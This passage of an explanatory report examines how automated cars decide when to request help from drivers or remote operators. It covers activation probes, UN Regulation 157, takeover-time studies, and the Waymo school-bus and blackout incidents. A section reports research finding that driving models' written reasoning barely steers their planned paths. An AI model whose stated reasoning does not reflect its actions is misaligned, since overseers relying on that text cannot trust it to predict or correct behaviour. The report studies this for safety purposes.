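A probe can find only what the planner's activations contain. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what the activations contain in three models trained on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. One learned to drive by imitating people and another by trial and error in a simulator. The third predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. For the two driving models, the researchers left out scenes with traffic lights, so the results don't directly apply to the dark junction.

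Researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid and trained linear probes on the activations of two driving models to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the imitation model's signal for the area around the colliding vehicle was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds before impact, and became clear only in the last second. The other model showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely for a firm comparison.

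One second is too late for a handover and often too late for braking to prevent a collision, as in Tempe. If a planner doesn't represent the danger until the final second, a failure probe on its activations has little to detect before then, though it might detect another kind of warning sign earlier, such as an unfamiliar scene. The grid is also coarse, with squares 12.5 metres wide, and a linear probe misses information the network stores in a more complicated form.

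Jeon and colleagues also tested whether wrong predictions cause bad plans or merely accompany them. They changed the activations for one nearby vehicle by adding the pattern that the probe associated with a different future position. A separate probe, on a later layer, estimated the car's own intended path. That path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model that learned by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for the third. In 34 of these 181 cases, the added pattern corrected a wrong prediction, and the intended path often became safer.

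The planners seem to use their predictions of other vehicles, at least sometimes. But nothing changed in more than a third of the cases, and the intended path is an estimate from inside the network, not a record of actual driving. Jeon and colleagues also found that the two driving models drove worse when all other vehicles were removed from the scene, which should have made driving easier, so the models apparently relied on traffic in ways that have little to do with avoiding it.

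These results suggest a monitor that wouldn't need recorded failures. A car could compare its internal prediction for each nearby vehicle with where that vehicle goes a second later, and treat repeated errors as a reason for caution. In Tempe, the car's system repeatedly mispredicted the woman's path for several seconds before the crash.

### Written reasoning as a trigger

The reasoning that some driving VLAs write can serve as a warning only if it is related to the path the model plans. If it is, text expressing uncertainty about a pedestrian could trigger a request for human help.

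In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on benchmark scenes. They kept the camera images fixed, edited each model's written reasoning and had the model produce a path from the edited text. One edit changed "left" to "right" in a sentence about nudging left around a stopped truck. Others negated the decision or substituted a sentence from a different scene. To isolate the effect of changing the meaning, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that preserved it.

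Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of a model's written reasoning moved its planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. This held across the models and both benchmarks. A model can therefore have "right" in its text and still plan much the same path as before, so the direction in its text is not a reliable guide to where the car will go. The researchers also erased the objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a vehicle ahead, and ran the models again. They conclude that the written reasoning is only weakly tied to the driving.

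This could be consistent with BLUE, where a gate raised SimLingo's success rate in simulation by deciding when it should write. Writing can change a model's later computation even if the content of the text matters little, and SimLingo was not among the four models.

Text that doesn't steer the car could still predict failure, because the text and the path depend on the same images, but a developer would have to measure whether it does, as with any other score. A mismatch between the text and the path might also be a useful signal, like disagreement between two models. But a calm explanation is weak evidence that the plan is safe, and a remote assistant who sees it should not assume it is the reason for what the car is about to do.

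### Before a probe could summon a person

Before using a probe to issue takeover requests, a developer would have to show that it predicts failures in places, weather and software versions that were absent from its training data. The probe should also outperform simpler signals, such as the car's position on the map or the probabilities the planner already produces, to show that the activations add information.

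A probe's false alarm rate is easier to measure than its detection rate, because uneventful driving is much more common than failure. To show with 95% confidence that a probe raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, a fleet would need about 300 hours of uneventful driving with no false alarms. Chen's experiment had 646 failures in 700 runs. If a driving system failed once in 10,000 decisions, collecting that many failures on the road would take about 6.5 million decisions, so most of them would have to come from simulation or from replays of recorded drives.

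Lead time should be tested with people. Volunteers in a driving simulator could receive takeover requests triggered by the probe, while a comparison group received the same number at random moments, as in Chen's controls. The experimenters would count the failures the volunteers prevented and the uneventful drives they disrupted. If the two groups did equally well, the probe would be useless for handover, even if its AUROC were high.

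If a probe passed testing and began triggering takeovers, the developer would lose the cases needed to train it further, because a takeover hides what the car would have done. Replaying those cases in a simulator recovers some of the missing outcomes. A fleet operator could also leave a random share of alarms unanswered, but only where the worst outcome would be a short delay.

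## Handing control to the driver in the seat

A takeover request helps only if the person in the driver's seat can act on it in time. For Level 3 motorway systems, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the minimum time the driver must have to respond, the warnings the car must give, and the checks it must make on the driver. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. A car approved under it should have handed over long before it reaches a dark city junction.

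The original regulation capped these systems at 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the cap has been 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop because no driver has taken over. Few private drivers have used these systems. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have sold Level 3 systems in Germany, but BMW is giving up its system and Mercedes-Benz is expected to cut back. German buyers may soon have little or nothing to choose from, though the cars already sold will keep issuing takeover requests for years.

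### What the car checks about the driver

The system can start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car must also have passed its self-check, and its on-board recorder must be working. If one of these conditions lapses during the drive, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once. (The regulation calls this a transition demand.)

The car can easily check whether the driver is present. It asks the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than one second or unbuckle the belt.

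To treat the driver as available to take over, the car must have found at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, for example from blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, or use of a control reserved for the driver. Otherwise, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable reaction, the car must issue a takeover request.

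If a driver loses consciousness just after giving those signs, the car may need 30 seconds to detect this, 15 more for the warning, and at least another 10 for the request. That makes 55 seconds before it begins to stop, in which it covers about two kilometres at 130 km/h. A manufacturer may design the car to react sooner. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if it meets something it can't handle.

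A driver absorbed in a film will usually pass the availability test, since people blink and move while watching. This is intended, because a Level 3 driver may look away from the road. The regulation has a stricter term, "attentive", for a driver who is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly as the driving task requires. Attention becomes important when the driver takes the wheel back.

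### From the request to the stop

When the car must request a takeover depends on how far ahead the problem can be foreseen. A planned event, such as reaching the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, is known in advance. The car must make the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a load falling from a lorry, can't be foreseen on a given trip, but the car's makers must expect it. The car must make the request as soon as it detects an unplanned event or a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

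If the driver does not respond, the request runs as follows:

| Time after the request starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Switches off films and other distractions on its own screens. Keeps driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. |
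| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop. Switches on the hazard lights and makes the signal more urgent. |

The ten seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer may give the driver longer. During this time the car may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance if something blocks the lane. The driver can still take over after the stopping manoeuvre has begun.

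As an exception, the car may begin stopping immediately after a severe failure, such as loss of electrical power, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A single failed sensor does not count unless something else also makes driving unsafe. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop. Separately, the car must brake or swerve to avoid any imminent crash, whether or not a takeover request is active.

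For a planned event, these rules give the driver quite a lot of time. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for this manoeuvre under the regulation. Unless the car slows down earlier, its takeover request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit.

An unplanned event may leave far less time. A system approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect what is up to 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. If a fallen load comes into view at that range, the driver can't have ten seconds to respond, so the car must be able to stop by itself. Braking at 5 m/s² takes about 130 of the 150 metres. In such a case the regulation relies on the car, not the driver, to prevent the collision. The system requests a takeover so that someone can deal with what comes next, such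 as finding a way around the load.

The driver can end the request in several ways. Taking hold of the wheel works only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, so grabbing it while looking at a phone is not enough. Steering hard enough also switches the system off, and the force required varies with the driver's attention. Braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel works too, and the regulation requires no attention check for this. A startled driver could therefore take control by stamping on the brake without understanding the scene.

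After the driver takes over, the car is not allowed to switch to a Level 2 function that keeps steering or controlling speed. It may gradually reduce its steering support while the driver gets used to the wheel, and emergency braking stays on.

### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the interval from the request to the moment the driver regains control. The time budget is the interval from the request to the system limit, which may be a blocked lane or the end of the ODD. The driver must regain control with enough of the budget left to act.

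Researchers disagree about takeover times partly because they define them differently. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Their systematic review covers 100 articles, six of which are themselves reviews.

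The main meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Liang and colleagues report that its study means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds.

The shortest and longest takeover times come from very different tasks. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds. The second group presumably could have been quicker but had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

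Researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, correlated conditions with takeover times across experiments, and used a statistical model that combined the two approaches. All three analyses showed that drivers took over faster in more urgent situations, and more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Drivers were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

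Practice is a reason to be cautious about the averages. A participant who has just done three simulated takeovers expects a fourth, but the owner of a Level 3 car may not have had a takeover request for weeks.

Findings on how traffic affects takeover time are mixed. In one experiment covered in the review by Liang and colleagues, mean takeover time rose by 0.6 to 1.0 seconds when traffic increased from at most 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane to between 10 and 20. Even denser traffic added little more. A phone conversation had a smaller effect than this increase in traffic, changing the mean by less than 0.4 seconds in every condition.

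Takeover time also depends on the time budget. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Drivers use some of the extra time they get, so a fast response to a late request doesn't show that the request came early enough.

### Why the mean is the wrong basis for a budget

If a car gave every driver 2.72 seconds, the average in the meta-analysis, a large share would not regain control in time. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but there is a long tail of slow ones. The 520 figures in the meta-analysis are also group averages, which hide the slowest individuals. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the meta-analysis, and note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

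A rough estimate of the tail's length assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed times. The ratio of the mean to the median then determines the spread, and this ratio was about 1.12 in the 14 studies that reported both figures. The last column uses the mean (4.33 seconds) and standard deviation (1.84 seconds) from an experiment with older drivers who were reading when the request came.

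| Time since the request | Still not in control, average case | Still not in control, older drivers reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 40% | 83% |
| 4 seconds | 15% | 50% |
| 7 seconds | 1.4% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.16% | 1.2% |

The percentages in the bottom rows are only rough because they depend heavily on the assumed distribution, but the pattern would hold under most reasonable changes to it. With a budget of seven seconds, which is common in experiments, one in 12 drivers in the slower group could fail to take control in time. Even 0.16% is more than five times the 0.03% failure threshold in the first example of the cost rule. Under the UN regulation, the car brings itself to a stop if the driver doesn't take over within ten seconds, so slow drivers are much less dangerous than in an experiment where the system simply switches off.

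The studies in the review recommend budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose to build a budget from two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to assess the scene and manoeuvre, and allows for errors in the prediction. Across ten studies, the buffer averages 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, which gives a budget of 8.65 seconds.

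This figure is probably too low. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or "at least" or "more than" that long. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not that it is enough. The study with the longest recommendation, 15 seconds, tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds.

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then worsen when it becomes needlessly long. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The downward half of the curve is plausible but less well supported. In a preprint of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) called the relationship a hypothesis that others still had to validate and quantify. One study found that elderly participants preferred a budget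 of 45 seconds to one of 15.

### Regaining the wheel without regaining awareness

A driver who has been reading can put both hands on the wheel within a couple of seconds and still not know what is happening. At roadworks, the driver has to notice the cones, understand that the lane is ending and predict whether the lorry alongside will leave a gap. Psychologists call this situation awareness. Some studies in the review found that the time people need to ready their hands and feet barely changes from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. If so, that time is a poor measure of how well they have understood a difficult scene. The experiment that made the seven-second budget popular also found that drivers given seven seconds had low situation awareness.

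The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* separates the factors that affect takeover time from those that affect driving afterwards. The time budget, repeated takeovers, hand-held tasks and silent failures (when the system fails without requesting a takeover) affect both. Fatigue, alcohol, trust in the system and hands-free tasks are listed only as affecting driving afterwards. A system that measured only how quickly a tired driver took over could easily miss the effect of fatigue on the driving that follows.

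The quality of a takeover is harder to measure than its speed. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature and no agreed standard. Some researchers count a takeover as good if the car never came close to hitting the obstacle. But a driver can achieve that by braking violently as soon as the alarm sounds, which is unpleasant for the passengers and may endanger the car behind.

The meta-analysis measured only time, so its average of 2.72 seconds is an estimate of when drivers begin to act, not of how long they need before they can drive safely.

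### Driver readiness as part of the decision to ask

The human's chance of failure, *h* in the cost rule, changes from minute to minute for a driver in the seat. It may be low when the driver is watching the road and close to 1 when the driver is asleep. A car that uses one average value for both states will rely too much on a sleeping driver.

Cameras that track gaze and posture, and sensors in the wheel and pedals, can supply some of the missing information. Liang and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts takeover time from when a driver's hands, feet and eyes will be ready. Another uses the car's motion and the driver's physiological signals, such as changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. Both networks gave useful predictions, but it is hard to tell what either bases them on.

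Designers may not be able to trust such signals as much as the review suggests. In the text, Liang and colleagues call visual attention a consistently validated predictor that is ready for use. But in their table of inputs they class it as "emerging", their lowest grade, and warn that poor light or an obstructed view can disrupt it. They give readings from the wheel and pedals the top grade in both the text and the table, but a driver who is watching a film isn't touching the wheel or the pedals.

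If a car predicts that the driver will be slow to take over, it can request the takeover earlier when the event is planned. When the event is unplanned, the car already has to make the request on detection, but it can slow down to give the driver more time. If roadworks begin 300 metres ahead, the car reaches them in 8.3 seconds at 130 km/h and in 13.5 seconds at 80 km/h. The prediction should be of a slow response, such as the time within which 99% of drivers in the same state would take over, because many drivers take longer than the mean, whether it is predicted or measured.

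### A gate for monitoring the driver

The monitor's reading of the driver can also be uncertain. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gate that decides whether to accept a quick model's reading, run a slower model or intervene. The quick model uses a short camera clip, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as low or high in about 3 milliseconds. The gate then estimates whether that answer is right, based on the model's confidence, the quality of the physiological signals, and whether the answer would change if the model used the camera alone.

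If the estimate is too low, the system can trigger a safety intervention, such as a warning, instead of classifying the driver. It can also query a large vision-language model, but that takes 8.6 seconds. This would use up most of the ten seconds after a takeover request, so it makes sense only before the car needs the driver. The large model was also less accurate than the quick one, and the system used it for only about 1% of the recordings.

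Qiu and colleagues chose the gate's threshold with a formula much like the one for takeover requests. It penalises interventions, delay and, most heavily, accepting a "low" reading when demand is high. On recorded data, the gate cut the share of high-demand cases wrongly accepted as low from 17.4% to 5.3%. A gate that intervened equally often but at random would have left 14.7%, and one based on the quick model's confidence 10.3%, so this gate is clearly better at finding the doubtful cases.

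The gate did not help the system recognise more of the high-demand drivers. The system misclassified some high-demand cases and left another 12.7% unclassified, so 18.0% had no correct reading, slightly more than the 17.4% without a gate. The gate turned silent errors into interventions, which is worthwhile if the intervention is a harmless chime, but less so if it is a takeover request to a driver already under strain.

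There is also reason to doubt what the quick model has learned. Its accuracy, averaged across low and high demand, was 91.0%, while a simple predictor given only the driver's scenario scored 90.9%. Combining the scenario with the model's scores raised the result to 92.4%, so the sensors add a little. The threshold also drifted for certain combinations of participant and scenario, so the calibration problem applies to measuring the human too. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether drivers with a "high" reading took over any worse, so their score can't yet stand in for *h*.

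### Showing the driver the car's uncertainty

A car can help the driver get ready to take over by showing how certain its driving system is, instead of working out how ready the driver is. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested this in a driving simulator. Participants did a visual search task while a display showed the system's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. They adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, understood critical situations better beforehand and took over more safely. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the search task.

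That is a worthwhile trade-off in a Level 2 car, where the driver should be watching anyway. It is much less attractive at Level 3, because people pay for the system so they can do something else, and a driver who has to keep checking a number is partly back to supervising the car. The UN regulation takes a simpler approach, requiring the status display to stay constant in normal operation and change when a request begins.

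A car could show its uncertainty only when its score is near the threshold for a takeover request, using a short notice such as "possible roadworks ahead". Drivers could then look up before they had to act, and would not be disturbed the rest of the time. The score would need to be well calibrated, though, or drivers would soon learn to ignore the notice.

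## Asking a remote operator

When a driverless car asks for help, the person who answers probably wasn't watching it a moment earlier. Much of what the public knows about this process comes from seven letters from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. They were replying to questions about remote staff that US Senator Edward Markey sent in February 2026, and his office later published the letters. Because the companies were describing their own systems to a critic, the letters are better evidence of what the equipment allows than of how well it works.

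### From the car to the operator and back

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. In an example from Motional's letter, a car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. It stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another. The agent can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors, but not those in the cabin. Zoox also shows its staff what the car intends to do next.

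Waymo sends each request to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. According to Waymo's letter, the simplest requests are about whether the cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones involve finding a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and the police. For example, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. Waymo's cars may also send a request as an extra check when they could confidently go ahead without help. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool.

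What the car does while it waits depends on the question. Waymo told Markey that the car keeps driving and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. But cars asking about dark traffic lights wait for the answer, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

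All seven companies say their cars can refuse bad advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a remote assistant suggested a path just as a cyclist was about to enter it. The car waited for the road to clear, backed up to make space, and rejoined the road when the assistant suggested doing so.

### Four kinds of answer

Remote staff can help in four main ways, which differ in how much of the driving decision they leave to the car.

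| What the person does | What the car still does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a fact or approves a plan | Decides how and when to move | Waymo, at dark traffic lights |
| Chooses a route or manoeuvre | Plans the exact path and drives it | Motional, two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area |
| Draws a path | Checks the path, then follows or refuses it | Waymo, around an obstacle |
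| Drives directly | Enforces limits such as a maximum speed | Tesla, at up to 10 mph |

A remote operator can confirm something quickly, but the confirmation covers only the question the car sends. For example, the operator may correctly confirm that the lights at a junction are out, and the car may still make a mistake because a police officer is directing traffic. Drawing a path for the car lets the operator take the officer into account, but it takes longer and requires more skill.

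Tesla is the only one of the seven to say that its staff may drive a car remotely. Staff normally give advice, change the car's path or send a command such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter, direct control is a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when a staff member takes over, and the software then limits it to 10 mph.

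Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. The tool would count as remote driving under the test Shi and colleagues propose if its command goes straight to the controllers or actuators, however slowly the car moves.

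### The effect of network delay

Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. With 250 milliseconds in each direction, a remote driver's view is a quarter of a second old and each command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. In that half-second, a car travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 0.4 metres at 2 mph, and the driver's reaction time adds to the distance. The delay is a good reason to set a low speed limit for direct control.

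The same delay matters much less when a stationary car needs a yes-or-no answer. The person takes several seconds to look at the scene and respond, so another half-second changes little. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats Waymo's longer delay to the Philippines as a serious safety risk. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra 100 milliseconds is therefore a weak argument against overseas assistants who only give advice.

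The missing worst-case figures are more worrying. May Mobility told Markey's staff that its delay is normally 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500, and Zoox gave a worst case of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case, and Waymo gave only medians. For the total time from request to answer, which matters more, Waymo gave only an average. An average can easily hide the rare late answers that caused most of the harm in the earlier cost example.

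### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the investigation is still open.

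The car was right to stop, and asking for help made the outcome worse. The car could refuse advice, but that didn't prevent the mistake, probably because it had little basis for rejecting this answer. It presumably asked about the bus because it couldn't tell whether the signals were active. By contrast, a car can reject a path that crosses a cyclist's because its own sensors detect the cyclist.

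Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt that cars will ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is reasonable when the advice is about what a scene means, but the companies may still be right about advice that would steer a car into something. The report also suggests that the assistant may have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images, but neither explanation looks likely. The assistants it criticises for lacking US licences work overseas, and a short network delay would make little difference to the view of a stationary bus. The NTSB has not explained what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong.

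Austin's school district has reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case on 25 March. Neither the NTSB's record nor the news report attributes those cases to remote staff. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after federal regulators began examining the problem, so software probably caused at least some of the cases.

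A company could require a second assistant to agree before a car acts on an answer that would be dangerous if wrong. That would roughly double the work for such questions, and two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how often assistants are wrong. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends an assistant's certification after a mistake until they have retrained, but it publishes no error rate. Markey asked each company to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported no such crashes or near misses. Waymo withheld the information as confidential on 17 February, five weeks after the error in Austin. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to their federal crash reports, which can easily miss a case like the one in Austin, where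 there was no collision.

### The missing request rates

Markey also asked how often cars request help, per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changes the car's plan. None of the seven companies gave either figure.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests gives little information about the driving system, because the cars resolve "a vast majority" of them before an assistant answers. May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing and that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality as its reasons for leaving out details. Tesla skipped the question and referred to trade secrets in general. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Zoox gave no reason.

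Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of requests could still have risen.

Markey's office accuses the companies of hiding how autonomous their cars are. It argues that if remote staff help often, the cars rely heavily on people even though nobody is steering them. It considers Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars.

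As the companies say, a raw count can mislead, because under the cost rule a high rate may reflect a low threshold instead of poor driving. That is a reason to publish more, including the share of requests that cars resolve by themselves and the share of answers that change a plan. Waymo bases part of its defence on the first share but doesn't publish it. It also already has data on request rates by city and time of day.

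Waymo's staffing figures don't settle the question either. In February it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and its cars provided 400,000 rides a week. (A later recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, so the ratio may have changed.) If each answer took 30 seconds, an invented figure, 70 assistants working nonstop could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 per ride. The true number is presumably well below that, but the staffing would allow anything from a rare request to several on every ride.

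### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

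According to Waymo's filing, some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to move the car in the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that a car which received help may not always have needed it.

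Suspending the service didn't clear the streets straight away. Reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline.

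Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. I think that is mostly right, although the rule that made cars request help and wait was part of their design. Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the trouble arose because hundreds of cars followed the same rule at once and a limited number of people were available to respond.

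### How a queue forms

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. A thousand cars are driving through a blackout, and each asks again after two minutes of driving.

If every car got its answer within 30 seconds, it would ask once every 2.5 minutes, and the fleet would make 400 requests a minute. The operators can't keep up with that. The queue therefore grows until the cars spend so much time waiting that they make only 140 requests a minute. Each car then completes one round of driving and waiting every 1,000/140 minutes, or about 7.1. It drives for two of those minutes, so its mean wait, including the 30 seconds with an operator, is

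1,000/140 − 2 ≈ 5.1 minutes.

At any moment, about 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 650 are in the queue. Changing the assumptions has a large effect:

| Cars | Minutes of driving between requests | Operators | Mean wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 70 | About 0.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 70 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 70 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 140 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 70 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 70 | About 0.5 |

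With 70 operators and two minutes between requests, there is hardly any queue up to about 350 cars. Beyond that, every additional 140 cars add a minute to the mean wait. A company could therefore see almost no delay for hours, then rapidly growing delays as more cars reach dark junctions. This fits a Waymo director's testimony to city supervisors, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, that the cars coped early in the blackout but the difficulties grew as it continued into the evening. Waymo has not published the request rates and answer times that would show whether its queue behaved this way.

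If the same 1,000 cars each sent a request about once an hour on an ordinary day, the 70 operators would receive fewer than 17 requests a minute and be idle almost 90% of the time. Cutting staff would then look reasonable, even though those operators would be needed in the next power cut.

A real blackout can also be worse than calculated, because a car may still be unable to move after an operator answers its request. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, the car at the front of the jam could be left waiting while they help the cars behind it.

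### A threshold that depends on the queue

When the queue for an operator is long, a car should ask for help only at a higher probability of failure. In the first example of the cost rule, a request cost 10 and the threshold for asking was a failure probability of 0.0003. If each minute of waiting at a junction adds another 10, a five-minute wait raises the cost of asking to 60 and the threshold to 0.0008. A car with a failure probability of 0.0005 should therefore ask on an ordinary day, when answers come within seconds, but cross the junction without help during the blackout.

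Even this understates the downside of asking, because each request also delays other cars. With 70 operators, one extra 30-second request delays every later car in the queue by about 0.4 seconds. If 650 cars are behind it, they wait nearly five minutes longer in total. A car can't calculate this total from its own sensor data, so the control centre would have to send it the expected wait or adjust the threshold for the whole fleet.

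Waymo has since made changes along these lines. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now alerts its staff, who can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks may well have suited a small fleet but not a larger one, even if the cars' judgement at dark junctions had not changed.

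Asking less often is also risky. During the power cut, traffic became so bad that police had to direct it by hand at some junctions, where human judgement is especially useful. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, then rolled forward into a collision after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, according to AutoSpies, citing Waymo's recall filing. There is no evidence that the blackout changes contributed, but the crash shows why a car should not treat every dark junction as routine just because the power is out across the area. It would be safer to raise the threshold for asking only where dark lights are the sole problem, and to put requests involving an officer at the front of the queue.

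The company can also shorten the queue by taking cars off the road. In the example, the wait would fall to about half a minute if 650 of the 1,000 cars parked. But cars that cross several dark junctions to reach a parking place may ask for help at each one, so the company has to act before the queue builds up.

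## Stopping when no human can help in time

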